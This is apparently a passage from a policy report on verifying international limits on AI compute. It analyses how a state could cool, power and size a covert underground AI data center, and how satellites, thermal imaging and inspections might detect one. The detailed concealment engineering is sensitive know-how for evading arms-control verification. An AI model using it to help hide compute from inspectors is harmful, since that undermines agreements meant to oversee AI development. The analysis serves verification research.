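The larger effect would be to make underground construction less suspicious. A big new cavern with a heavy power supply stands out when few countries build them. If governments routinely bury computers to protect them from drones, the tunnels and heaps of rock will have an innocent explanation. An agreement could limit the problem by applying the same rules to underground sites as to others. The MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored clusters would already apply underground, so an undeclared site would be a breach even if the state had a good reason to bury it. Inspectors would also have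 to confirm that the halls they visited were the only ones in the mountain.

Open hardening may be limited, though. Brookings doubts that it would reliably protect a site from long attacks by cheap drones or damage to the power supply. A site that only needs protection can also leave its power lines and cooling equipment in view, so building many such sites would not teach a state how to hide those parts.

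### Mainly a cost in time

Under the accounting formula, the delay from digging reduces a state's covert compute much more than the added cost does. With a fixed budget, a 2% to 6% rise in total cost leaves the state with 94% to 98% of its compute. If the open version of a program could train for three years, an eight-month delay leaves the covert version with 78% of its compute, and a two-year delay leaves it with 33%. A state could avoid most of this penalty if it had a suitable mine or had dug its caverns before the agreement began, when an empty hall would not have broken any rule.

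## Getting rid of the heat

A cluster hidden inside a mountain still has to get rid of its heat. The electricity it uses turns into heat, so the 100 MW reference site gives off about 100 MW of heat for as long as it runs. A site that burned fuel to make its own electricity would also have to get rid of the waste heat from its generators.

If none of this heat escaped, the air in the reference site's 300,000 cubic meters of halls and tunnels would warm by one degree about every four seconds. In an AI data center built openly, as Epoch AI describes it, the liquid that cools the chips passes its heat to a loop of water. A chiller, which works like a refrigerator, then moves the heat outdoors. Some chillers pass it to evaporative cooling towers, and others blow outside air over their coils. To avoid this visible equipment, a builder has to put the heat into a river, a lake, the sea, the air or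 the rock.

### How much water or air 100 MW needs

The amounts below follow from how much heat each material absorbs. A kilogram of water, for example, absorbs about 4,200 joules for each degree Celsius it warms, so 100 million joules a second will warm about 2,400 kilograms of water by 10 degrees each second.

| Where the heat goes | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowing water, warmed by 10°C | 0.24 m³ a second | 2.4 m³ a second | 24 m³ a second |
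| Evaporating water | 360 tonnes a day | 3,600 tonnes a day | 36,000 tonnes a day |
| Air, warmed by 10°C | 830 m³ a second | 8,300 m³ a second | 83,000 m³ a second |
| Rock, warmed by 20°C over a year | 7 million m³ | 72 million m³ | 720 million m³ |

Many small rivers carry 2.4 cubic meters of water a second, but the site would heat the whole of such a river by 10 degrees, so it would need a larger one. A river carrying 24 cubic meters a second would end up one degree warmer downstream. A lake loses very roughly 20 to 40 watts per square meter of surface for each degree above its usual temperature, so 100 MW would keep 2.5 to 5 square kilometers of lake one degree warmer. Even much smaller amounts of heat can be noticeable near the outlet. Liu and Bermudez (2017), in *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility*, inferred from a plume of probably warm water that a small reactor was running.

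Mines often have too little water nearby. Physicists planned an experiment, IsoDAR, for a Japanese mine that already houses two neutrino detectors, KamLAND and Super-Kamiokande. It would need five cubic meters of water a minute, warmed by 10 degrees, to remove about 3.5 MW. The reference site would need almost 30 times as much water. The design report for the experiment's buildings and services, *IsoDAR@KamLAND* (2017), finds that even IsoDAR's smaller supply is not available close to KamLAND. IsoDAR would have to draw water farther downstream, partly because Super-Kamiokande uses the same stream to keep its temperature steady. Digging for another experiment also seems to have changed how water flows through the mine. An earlier report on the technical equipment, *IsoDAR@KamLAND* (2015), proposes a small cooling tower at the mine entrance in case the water comes out warmer than the legal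 limit for the river.

Cooling by evaporation needs less than a fiftieth as much water as cooling by warming water, because evaporating water absorbs far more heat than warming it. But the vapor escapes, so the site needs a constant supply. Operators also have to drain some water to stop salts from building up, which typically adds a quarter to a half to the 3,600 tonnes that evaporate each day. A reservoir as large as the reference site's entire excavation would run dry in under three months.

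Cooling equipment can be compact. According to the CIA's *Somewhere in Siberia*, each cooling tower at a power plant in Tomsk dissipated 200 to 220 MW, so one tower of that type could serve two reference sites. But the tower's visible plume could expose a secret project. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet atomic project, faced this problem in 1945 when choosing a site for the country's first plutonium plant. In a letter quoted in Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, he warned that steam from cooling towers would give the plant away, especially in winter. He wanted to build beside Lake Kyzyltash in the Urals, where the plant would need no towers. Others objected that the lake would serve as a landmark for enemy aircraft, but Kurchatov pointed out that the area had many similarly shaped lakes. The government built the plant at Kyzyltash.

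Air is available everywhere, but it holds so little heat that the reference site would need 8,300 cubic meters of it a second. Forcing that much through one of the site's 70-square-meter access tunnels would take a wind of about 120 meters a second, stronger than any hurricane. At a more practical 10 meters a second, the site would need 12 such tunnels to bring air in and another 12 to let it out. Water could carry the same heat outside through a pipe about 1.2 meters wide, with a second pipe for the return. A buried site that releases its heat to the air would therefore use water to carry the heat out and put its coolers on the surface, as an open site does.

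### Why rock cannot absorb it

The mountain around an underground site contains enough cool rock, in principle, to absorb the site's heat. The reference site gives off about 3.2 x 10^15 joules in a year, which would warm 72 million cubic meters of rock (a cube a little over 400 meters on a side) by 20 degrees.

But heat moves through rock very slowly. The distance it spreads is roughly the square root of the product of the time and the rock's thermal diffusivity, which is about 10^-6 square meters per second. This gives 5 to 6 meters in a year and about 18 meters in ten years. The walls, floors and ceilings of the reference site would total about 120,000 square meters. The first six meters of rock behind them contain about 700,000 cubic meters, or 1% of the volume the site needs.

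A sealed site of this size could therefore shed only about 1 MW into the rock in its first year, the heat from about 700 H100s, and less in every later year as the rock warmed. Boreholes would reach more rock, but with holes 10 meters apart, each meter of hole would reach 100 cubic meters, so the site would need 720 kilometers of boreholes for every year it ran. Groundwater flowing through the rock could carry away more heat, but the site would then depend on water again.

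Storing the heat in an underground reservoir does not work either, even for a single training run. The heat from 100 days of training would warm 10 million cubic meters of water by 20 degrees, which is as much water as all of Helsinki's tunnels and caverns could hold.

### What cooling costs in computing power

Cooling uses electricity that could otherwise run chips. According to figures that Teague and colleagues cite, ventilation and air conditioning historically used about 25% to 40% of the electricity in air-cooled data centers on land. In the first test of Microsoft's Project Natick, at a depth of 11 meters, cooling used 3%. At these rates, a 100 MW undersea data center would have 97 MW left for everything else, about 30% to 60% more than the 60 to 75 MW left in one on land.

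An AI data center built today would gain much less than this from cold water. The land figures come from a 2016 study and describe ordinary data centers, while the Natick test was a single rack of about 24 servers off the coast of California. Specialized AI data centers had an average PUE of 1.14 in 2023, which means that cooling and all other losses together took about 12% of a site's power, and even perfect cooling could not save more than that. But the Natick result suggests that a hidden site with plenty of cold water need not use more electricity for cooling than an open one.

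The penalty is larger if hiding forces the site to rely on chillers. An air-cooled chiller typically moves three to four units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses. At 3.5 units, a 100 MW site would use 22 MW for chillers and have 78 MW left for its computers. Adding electrical losses brings the PUE to about 1.4, the figure that reduced the covert program's compute by 14% in the earlier example.

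Pumping takes little power by comparison. Moving 2.4 cubic meters a second through a 1.2-meter pipe to a river 10 kilometers away and back would take about 1.3 MW, mostly to overcome friction. Raising the water 100 meters would take another 3 MW. A closed loop can avoid the extra 3 MW, because the water coming down balances the water going up.

If the cooling still falls short, the operator has to run the chips more slowly. Soviet engineers had to make a similar adjustment at the lakeside plutonium plant. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov 2011) reports that Kurchatov proposed running the plant's first reactor at 170 to 190 MW in winter but about 20% lower, at 140 to 150 MW, in summer, when the lake was warmer.

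A data center that had to cut its heat by 20% would lose less than 20% of its computing. In the simplest model, a chip's power rises with the cube of its speed, because running faster also takes a higher voltage. Cutting power by 20% then lowers speed by only 7%. Real clusters would lose more than that, since memory, switches and pumps draw nearly the same power at any speed, so the processors would have to cut their own power by more than 20%. Even so, a shortage of cooling for a few hot weeks would have little effect on a run that lasted months.

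### Warm-water cooling

Recent liquid-cooled AI systems can run on water at about 40 to 45°C, which is hotter than the outdoor air in most of the world for nearly the whole year. On most days, pumps and fans can therefore move the heat from the water to the air without a chiller. If these used 5 MW of the reference site's 100 MW, 95 MW would remain for the computers and electrical losses, compared with 78 MW for a site with chillers.

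Hotter coolant also reduces the flow of river water that the site needs. If the site could warm river water from 10°C to 40°C instead of 20°C, it would need 0.8 cubic meters a second instead of 2.4. Diakov reports that from 1954 engineers raised the water flow through the first Soviet plutonium reactor to 7,000 cubic meters an hour and the outlet temperature to as much as 95°C. The reactor then averaged about 600 MW on less than 2 cubic meters of water a second.

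A site that released a third as much water, at 30 degrees above the river's temperature instead of 10, would release the same total heat. After the water had mixed, the river would be just as warm in either case. An air-cooled site would still need thousands of cubic meters of air a second and coolers on the surface to handle it.

Warm-water cooling helps open sites too, so it reduces the concealment penalty only where hiding would otherwise force a site to use chillers. Whether a site can use warm water also depends on its chips. Many H100 servers are air-cooled, and a state that had secretly stockpiled them would have to refit them or use cooler water. Even in newer systems, some parts may need cool air.

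### Dispersing heat in the sea

The sea can absorb far more heat than any data center produces, but the heat takes time to spread. Teague and colleagues calculated how much 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed would warm the surface. They assumed 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each, for a total load of 150 to 200 MW, at a depth of about 35 meters, which is about as deep as the deepest commercial pods today. With 15 to 30 meters between the centers of neighboring pods, the cluster would cover about 1.7 to 9 hectares.

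Their method treats the current as a stream that passes over the cluster and carries its heat away:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water x current speed x width of cluster x depth of mixing)

Teague and colleagues compare the result with the natural variation in surface temperature, which is 0.3 to 0.5°C in the steadier oceans. For an unfavorable case, they assumed that a cluster 100 meters wide released 200 MW and that the heat mixed into a layer of water only 10 meters thick, as it might in summer. A current of 0.17 meters a second would then keep the rise to 0.3°C. They write that coastal currents are usually much faster than this. The 100 MW reference site would need a current only half as fast.

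Calm water would warm much more. In a lake where wind moves the water at half a centimeter a second, 150 MW of heat from a cluster 300 meters wide would warm the water by 0.68°C if it mixed through all 35 meters of depth, and by about 2.4°C if it mixed through only 10 meters. Teague and colleagues conclude that this warming effectively rules out sheltered inlets and lakes, where construction would otherwise seem easiest to hide.

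Teague and colleagues acknowledge that these are order-of-magnitude estimates, and some of the assumptions could make them too high or too low. The formula assumes a steady current, but tidal currents slow and reverse, which can carry warm water back over the cluster. In summer, however, a warm surface layer floats on colder water, and heat released at 35 meters might stay below it. The estimates also apply only to heat spread over many pods. An underground site on the coast would normally discharge through a single pipe, so the water near the outlet would be much warmer. Teague and colleagues cite a study in which satellites followed the surface plume from a 5,900 MW Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers.

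### The underground reactors at Zheleznogorsk

The Soviet Union got rid of far more heat from inside a mountain than any data center gives off today. In 1950 it approved a plutonium complex beside the Yenisei River in Siberia, at a closed city now called Zheleznogorsk. The complex's three reactors were in tunnels 250 to 300 meters underground, to protect them from an American nuclear attack. They started up in 1958, 1961 and 1964, according to Interfax's *Russia closes last plutonium-producing reactor*, and the last one ran until 2010. Diakov writes that each was designed to produce 1,450 MW of heat, and that engineers later raised this to 2,000 MW.

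*Impact of the Release of Radioactive Materials from Krasnoyarsk-26 to the Yenisei* (Parker, Waters and colleagues, 1999) reports that the first two reactors took cooling water from the river and returned it directly, while the third had a closed primary circuit and supplied heat and electricity to the city. Diakov's table lists all three as using river water directly, but the 1999 paper describes the third reactor's cooling in more detail. At full power, the first two alone produced about 4,000 MW of heat, 40 times as much as the reference site.

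The Yenisei made this possible. It carries an average of 2,760 cubic meters a second at 7°C, and a dam upstream has evened out the flow since 1967. Near the city of Krasnoyarsk, a short way upstream, the river stays free of ice all year. Fully mixed into the average flow, 4,000 MW of heat would warm the river by only about a third of a degree, and the reference site's 100 MW would warm it by less than a hundredth of a degree.

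Reactors run much hotter than chips, so the comparison overstates how large a data center the same tunnels could cool. If the water left the first two reactors at 95°C, as it did at the lakeside plant, the two would have needed about 11 cubic meters a second in total. That flow would cool a data center of about 450 MW if the water warmed by 10 degrees, or one of nearly 1,400 MW, close to the size of today's largest sites, if it warmed by 30. Engineers in the 1950s could therefore move enough water through a mountain to cool a frontier-scale cluster.

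The site's planners had to find a mountain beside one of the world's largest rivers, and the first reactor started up eight years after the decision to build. Bukharin reports that more than 27,000 prisoners were there in 1953. Much of this effort went into the reactors and the plutonium separation plant. A data center would need neither, and it would release no radioactivity into the river.

The mountain did not hide the complex either. By 1965, according to Bukharin, American intelligence had identified every Soviet center that produced material for nuclear bombs. The Landsat satellites came later, and their thermal images can show warm water from reactors in rivers and lakes (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000, *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*).

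Some of the heat could also go to city heating. At another closed city, near Tomsk, one reactor supplied 200 MW of heat to homes, twice the output of the reference site. But homes need little heat in summer, while a data center produces as much as it does in winter, so city heating alone could not replace river cooling.

### Physics, location and money

Only two of these limits are physical, and no amount of spending can remove them. A site has to release as much heat as it uses in electricity, and rock can absorb only about a hundredth of the heat from a 100 MW site. A large cluster therefore cannot be sealed off from its surroundings.

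Everything else depends on location. To keep a river's average warming to one degree, the reference site needs a flow of 24 cubic meters a second, and a gigawatt site needs 240. A coast with a steady current can replace the river. The state also needs sound rock and a large power supply within reach of the same water. Norway's Lefdal mine has all of these, but at the Japanese mine, the water closest to the detectors could not provide even 3.5 MW of cooling. A state with few suitable rivers or coasts would have few possible sites, and other governments could identify them too.

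Where water is within reach, the remaining penalty is modest. Even at $5 million a kilometer, 20 kilometers of pipe would cost $100 million, or about 3% of the price of the reference site. Bernstein estimates that cooling accounts for 4% of a site's cost, so tripling the price of cooling would add another 8%. With a fixed budget, these two increases would leave the state with about 90% of the compute it could otherwise have bought. If power is a tighter limit than money, a site with cold water loses almost no compute, and one that has to use chillers loses about 14%.

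## Generating power away from the grid

A data center that draws 100 MW from the public grid needs a substation and high-voltage lines, and it appears in the utility's records. A covert program could avoid all three by generating its own electricity, which Koopmanschap and Barten think is relatively easy at any scale. They also point out that outsiders can monitor power use only if the utility cooperates, so a government that controls its utilities could stay on the grid and hide the records, though the lines would be harder to hide.

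### Fuel and waste heat

An engine or turbine turns only part of its fuel's energy into electricity. At 40% efficiency, the 100 MW reference site would burn fuel at a rate of 250 MW, or 21.6 trillion joules a day. A cubic meter of natural gas contains about 38 million joules and a kilogram of diesel about 43 million, which gives the daily amounts below.

| Facility power | Natural gas a day | Or diesel a day | Diesel in 30-tonne truckloads | Total heat, with generators |
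|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 57,000 m³ | 50 tonnes | 2 | 25 MW |
| 100 MW | 570,000 m³ | 500 tonnes | 17 | 250 MW |
| 1,000 MW | 5.7 million m³ | 5,000 tonnes | 170 | 2,500 MW |

The reference site would use as much gas as about 170,000 homes that each burned 1,200 cubic meters a year.

Of the 250 MW, 150 MW becomes waste heat at the generators, and the other 100 MW becomes heat in the data center. Burying the generators with the computers would therefore multiply the underground heat load by 2.5. Removing all of that heat with river water that warms by 10 degrees would take 6 cubic meters a second instead of 2.4. In practice, much of the generators' heat leaves in the exhaust, which needs a separate vent out of the mountain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists exhaust stacks among the features that identify gas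 turbines from above.

### Gas turbines and engines

xAI opened its first Colossus cluster in about four months partly because it made its own electricity. It began bringing truck-mounted gas generators to the Memphis site in June 2024 and powered its first chips in early September, according to Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*. The company also rented 16 MW turbines to avoid the wait for new ones, according to Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*. By mid-2026, its Memphis-area sites had 1,498 MW of gas turbines running, enough for 15 reference sites.

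xAI's turbines in Memphis were easy to see. Aerial photographs taken for local critics of the project showed 35 of them by April 2025, when xAI had been offered permits for only 15.

Few other companies have matched this speed. Thomas counted 59 American data centers that plan to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW. Only about 2 GW of that was running in mid-2026, and xAI had three quarters of it. The developer Crusoe ordered its first turbines in December 2024 and completed a 360 MW plant at the Stargate site in Abilene 13 months later. Other projects have stalled. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a 2.45 GW campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building, and a partner of Microsoft has struggled to get an air permit in New Jersey. A state could grant its own secret project any permit, but the project would still need a pipeline to supply its gas.

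A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators. Pandey and colleagues describe a 200 MW site with either 26 engines of 11 MW each or nine turbines of 30 MW each, which is 35% to 43% more capacity than it uses. At the same ratio, the reference site would need 135 to 143 MW of capacity. Engines cost $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, as do turbines derived from jet engines, so the generators would cost $230 million to $290 million, or 8% to 10% of the price of the open site.

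A state that could get spare generators would do better to buy them, although a covert program could do without them because training can restart after an interruption. According to S&P Global (2026), a gas plant that is a data center's only source of power is typically out of service 2% of the time because of faults and 7% for maintenance. Without spares, the site would therefore lose about 9% of its operating time and save only 2% to 3% of its price.

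An off-grid training cluster also needs batteries, because its power use can jump or fall by megawatts in less than a second, faster than an engine or turbine can follow. The 350 MW plant that the energy company Williams is building for Meta in Bowling Green, Ohio, will have batteries that can deliver 339 MW.

On-site power costs more than grid power, but estimates of the difference vary. Rabobank gives 10 to 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for on-site generation and 9 to 9.5 cents for grid power. According to *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026), an efficient gas plant can produce power for 4.7 cents, but the complete supply for a site costs about 11.4 cents. Small plants of 10 to 20 MW are much more expensive, at 25 to 30 cents according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). Splitting a cluster among many small hidden sites would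 therefore raise the price of its power.

### The turbine backlog

A state that ordered a large gas turbine today would wait for years. In July 2026, GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW and lead times of three years or more (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). It expects that high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). Supply is also growing, as the main manufacturers expand production and the Italian company Ansaldo returns to the American market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

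A 100 MW site does not need heavy-duty turbines, which have the longest waits. Pandey and colleagues give lead times of 12 to 36 months for smaller turbines and 15 to 24 months for engines. Some suppliers also refurbish old machines, and one company turns Boeing 747 engines into 50 MW generators.

The backlog would affect states that import turbines much more than states that make them. The reference site's generators would amount to about 0.1% of GE Vernova's backlog, so a state with its own turbine industry could move a secret order to the front of the queue with little effect on other customers. An importing state would have to wait its turn, and the manufacturer would know that the state had bought a power plant.

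Even a long wait for generators might not delay the site, because the state could order them when it started digging. An underground site in good rock takes 20 months to three years to open, about as long as most of the smaller generators take to arrive.

### Fuel cells and diesel

Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas without burning it. Bloom Energy, the main supplier to data centers, planned to deliver on-site power to Oracle within 90 days, according to TechTarget. Its units turn roughly half of the gas's energy into electricity. At 52% efficiency, the reference site would need about 430,000 cubic meters of gas a day. It would release 190 MW of heat in total instead of 250 MW, which would make a buried plant easier to cool.

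Fuel cells cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, about twice as much as turbines. In one recent contract, Bloom will install 328 MW of fuel cells to guarantee about 250 MW of power. At that ratio, fuel cells for the reference site would cost $390 million to $525 million. Fuel cells are also less proven at this size. At the end of 2025, the largest fuel-cell plants in operation produced tens of megawatts, although the New Mexico campus plans to use up to 2.45 GW.

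Diesel needs no pipeline, and many data centers already use diesel generators for backup. But the fuel is expensive. At an assumed price of $1,000 a tonne, the fuel alone would cost 21 cents per kilowatt-hour. Engines that run all year also need frequent servicing. Based on the service intervals that Pandey and colleagues give for small gas engines, a 100 MW plant would need about two engine services a week.

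A program could store diesel in advance for a single training run. The fuel for 100 days at the reference site would fill about 60,000 cubic meters, a fifth of the site's volume. Running the site for three years would take nearly 550,000 tonnes, so a program that trained continuously would depend on regular deliveries.

### Solar power and hydropower

Solar panels use no fuel but take up a lot of land. In a sunny place, a panel's average output is about 20% to 25% of its maximum, so supplying an average of 100 MW would take 400 to 500 MW of panels. At the 4.17 acres per megawatt that Newkirk and colleagues assume, these would cover about 7 to 8 square kilometers, twice the area of the whole Stargate site in Abilene. Getting through cloudy weather would take still more panels, as well as large batteries.

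The price of off-grid power depends largely on the worst few days of the year. Newkirk and colleagues compared two places with almost the same annual sunshine, dry western Colorado and a foggy part of northern California. Power cost 21 cents per kilowatt-hour in Colorado and 61 cents in California, which had much less sun in its worst five-day stretches. They assumed that the site would distribute direct current, which saves equipment but has not been tried at this scale. In West Texas, power costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour with that design and 33 cents with a conventional one. Either would take about two years to build.

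A small gas plant can cover cloudy days more cheaply than extra batteries can. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) proposes getting 90% of the electricity from the sun and 10% from gas. The reference site would then need an average of only 57,000 cubic meters of gas a day, or 50 tonnes of diesel. This would greatly reduce fuel deliveries, but the panels would still be visible, and a large solar farm with no grid connection would raise questions.

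Hydropower suits a hidden site better. The flow it needs depends on how far the water falls:

flow = power ÷ (density of water x gravity x height of fall x efficiency)

At 90% efficiency, a hydropower station needs 113 cubic meters of water a second to generate 100 MW if the water falls 100 meters, or 23 if it falls 500 meters. The same water could cool the computers, and would warm by about 0.2°C in the first case and 1°C in the second. Engineers often put hydropower stations inside mountains for reasons unrelated to concealment, and their electricity is usually cheap.

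Few places have enough water and a steep enough fall for a 100 MW hydroelectric station, and the flow has to last through the dry season. A new dam of this size usually takes at least five years to build and is visible from space. A state could take over an existing station much sooner, but that would take 100 MW from the public supply.

### Could naval reactors power a hidden site?

Scher and Thiergart suggest that substantial covert power generation may be possible, citing naval reactors as evidence. These reactors are compact and can run for years without refueling. If the reference site used reactors like those on Russia's floating power plant, the Akademik Lomonosov, it would split only about 170 kilograms of uranium a year, so it would avoid the daily fuel deliveries that a diesel plant needs.

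Marine reactors are powerful enough for a site of this size. The Akademik Lomonosov's two reactors, based on an icebreaker design, each supply 35 MW of electricity. Public estimates put the propulsion power of an American Virginia-class submarine at about 30 MW. The reference site would therefore need three or four reactors of this size. A single reactor from an American aircraft carrier, which provides roughly 100 MW of propulsion, might be enough.

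Building rates are a much tighter limit. American shipyards have recently delivered only about 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year, so the reference site would need about three years' worth of their reactors, and a gigawatt site nearly 30 years' worth. The United States starts a new aircraft carrier only about every five years. Russia took more than 12 years to build the Akademik Lomonosov and connect it to the grid. Only six countries operate nuclear-powered submarines, and most other states would have to develop a reactor before they could build one in secret.

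Navies hide where their submarines are, but other governments know the submarines exist and which shipyards build them. A covert program would also have to hide the construction of its reactors, or explain why a shipyard was making more reactors than its ships needed. The underground reactor at Zheleznogorsk that supplied electricity is a closer precedent, but it took 14 years from approval to start-up, and the complex did not stay secret.

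Reactors also make cooling harder. Each reactor on the Akademik Lomonosov produces about 150 MW of heat for its 35 MW of electricity, so three would release 450 MW. A reactor has no exhaust to carry heat away, so nearly all of this would go into water. If the water warmed by 10 degrees, the site would need about 11 cubic meters a second, more than four times what the computers alone would need.

Pandey and colleagues expect commercial small reactors to add little new power for data centers over the next three years or so. At an assumed $10,000 to $15,000 per kilowatt, 100 MW of reactor capacity would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion, a third to a half of the price of the whole open site.

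Naval reactors show that a few states could power a site of about 100 MW without a grid connection or regular fuel deliveries if they planned many years ahead, but they are poor evidence that any state could power a gigawatt site in secret.

### Does the price of electricity matter?

The options compare as follows. The reactor figure spreads the assumed purchase price over 30 years at 7% interest and leaves out running costs.

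| Source | Cost per kilowatt-hour | Time to first power | Main limit on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 8–10 cents | 2.5–5 years in most of the US | Spare grid capacity |
| Small gas turbines and engines | 10–17 cents, or 25–30 for a 10–20 MW plant | 4 months if rented, 1–3 years if new | Gas pipeline |
| Fuel cells | Probably similar to turbines | 3 months at best | Gas pipeline and factory output |
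| Diesel | 21 cents for fuel alone | 1–2 years for new engines | Fuel deliveries |
| Solar with batteries | 21–61 cents | 2 years | Land and cloudy weather |
| Hydropower | Often no more than the grid | 5 years or more for a new dam | Flow and height of fall |
| Naval-type reactors | 10–15 cents for the reactor alone | 12 years for Russia's floating plant | Number of reactors a state can build |

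Electricity is such a small share of a data center's cost that even these prices may not matter much. In Epoch AI's model, paying 30 cents per kilowatt-hour would add only about 18% to the annual cost. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling an open 100 MW site in the United States that is worth about $10 billion over 12 years. Doubling the price of electricity costs the owner $441 million over that period, while opening a year late costs about $550 million.

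Grid power for the reference site would cost about $220 million over three years. Gas would cost about $170 million at $7.70 per million British thermal units, the price Newkirk and colleagues use for eastern Colorado, and the generators would cost another $230 million to $290 million. Leaving the grid would therefore add about $180 million to $240 million, or 6% to 8% of the price of the open site. Diesel would add about 20%. On a fixed budget, the state would keep more than 90% of its compute using gas and about 83% using diesel. Batteries and maintenance would reduce these shares a little.

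The objection is therefore right about money, but the state also has to get the generators in time. How much time it loses by hiding depends on how quickly it could have connected an open site to the grid. In the United States, connecting often takes several years and developers build their own plants because it is faster, so going off-grid might not delay a covert program at all. China, by contrast, has more than enough power to run every chip it can plausibly make, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. It could probably connect an open site quickly, so waiting for generators would put a covert site behind an open one.

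Fuel supply becomes the tighter limit as a site grows. A 10 MW site would need two truckloads of diesel a day, which is no more than many ordinary businesses receive. The reference site would need 17 truckloads a day, a gas pipeline, or a location in one of the few places with enough hydropower. A gigawatt site running on diesel would empty a 50,000-tonne tanker every ten days.

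## How large a single hidden site could be

A state that could build, cool and power a large underground cluster would still have to hide it from other governments. The single-site ceiling is the largest power draw a site could have and still plausibly stay hidden. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and stand close together, usually less than 10 km apart, so a single site can include several buildings.

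A hidden site could physically be far larger than any a state is likely to build. The water that cooled two of the underground reactors at Zheleznogorsk could have cooled a data center of 450 to 1,400 MW. The practical limit is lower because generators, fuel and suitable terrain are harder to find for larger sites, but a great power could probably still build a site of several hundred megawatts away from the grid. The risk of detection is likely to keep hidden sites well below that size.

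How much risk is too much depends on the state and on how long the site has to last. If other governments had a 20% chance of finding it each year, it would have about an even chance of lasting three years. If they had a 50% chance each year, it would have one chance in eight. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a standard rule from the mathematics of inspections, under which a rational state cheats only if

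probability of detection < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A state that expected to gain three times as much from success as it would lose from exposure would accept up to a 75% risk of exposure. If it expected to lose three times as much as it would gain, it would accept only up to 25%. A government that thinks advanced AI would be decisive would therefore accept a higher risk.

### Recognizing a data center by its cooling equipment

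From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, apart from its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this equipment becomes less noticeable as a site shrinks. A 10 MW site usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are only economic above 5 to 10 MW. Its computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and a row of tall towers beside such a small building is unusual. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones.

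A 1 MW site can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100 kW site fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

The main published test of whether data centers can be recognized in satellite images used a classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer released in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, in a sample of data centers that no one was trying to hide, the classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

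Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites were in the sample, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. The classifier's true miss rate could be as high as 10% if it found all of 30 large sites, but only as high as about 1% if it found all of 300.

The test also leaves the exact limit uncertain. The sample seems to have had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might have found a 5 MW site or missed a 9 MW one. Parshall also writes that satellites can readily detect sites above about 10 MW, but cites Koopmanschap and Barten, who acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

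Searching a whole country is harder than classifying a set of images, because even a low error rate produces many false alarms across so many buildings. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce about 5,900 false leads.

A buried site that puts its heat into a river is even harder to find, because it has no cooling towers for a satellite to photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody hides them, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They think hiding 100,000 would be difficult, though they say they are very uncertain about concealment. At 1.4 kW per chip, sites in that range would draw 14 to 140 MW.

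### Watching construction from orbit

Satellites are better at following a known project than at finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists reached this conclusion after studying images of two large data centers, one in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis.

The Ajman project is the same size as the reference site, with 20 halls of 5 MW each and a footprint of 100,000 square meters. Its developer, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. The earliest image, from May 2024, shows only two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. An analyst who did not know about the project would have had no reason to think from that image that it was a data center.

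Analysts estimated Colossus's power at 200 to 500 MW from its visible cooling equipment. The published figure was 300 MW. A rival government could therefore roughly estimate the size of an ordinary data center, but only after recognizing it as one.

The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack a distinctive appearance. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that some sites will be too obscure to find, and that the many below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That is weak evidence about hiding, though, because Epoch AI was looking only for large sites and had no spies or inspectors.

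A government can afford the images. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so imaging all of China once would cost at least $140 million. Deciding which buildings to examine more closely is harder than paying for the images.

Other sensors help with parts of this problem. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Landsat 8's thermal images have a resolution of only 100 meters, but Teague and colleagues describe a newer commercial satellite, HotSat-2, with a resolution of 3.5 meters by day or night. Scher and Thiergart suggest that thermal images could reveal a working data center because its temperature may stay nearly constant all day. They also note that agencies already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction, but that these may not distinguish digging for a data center from other digging.

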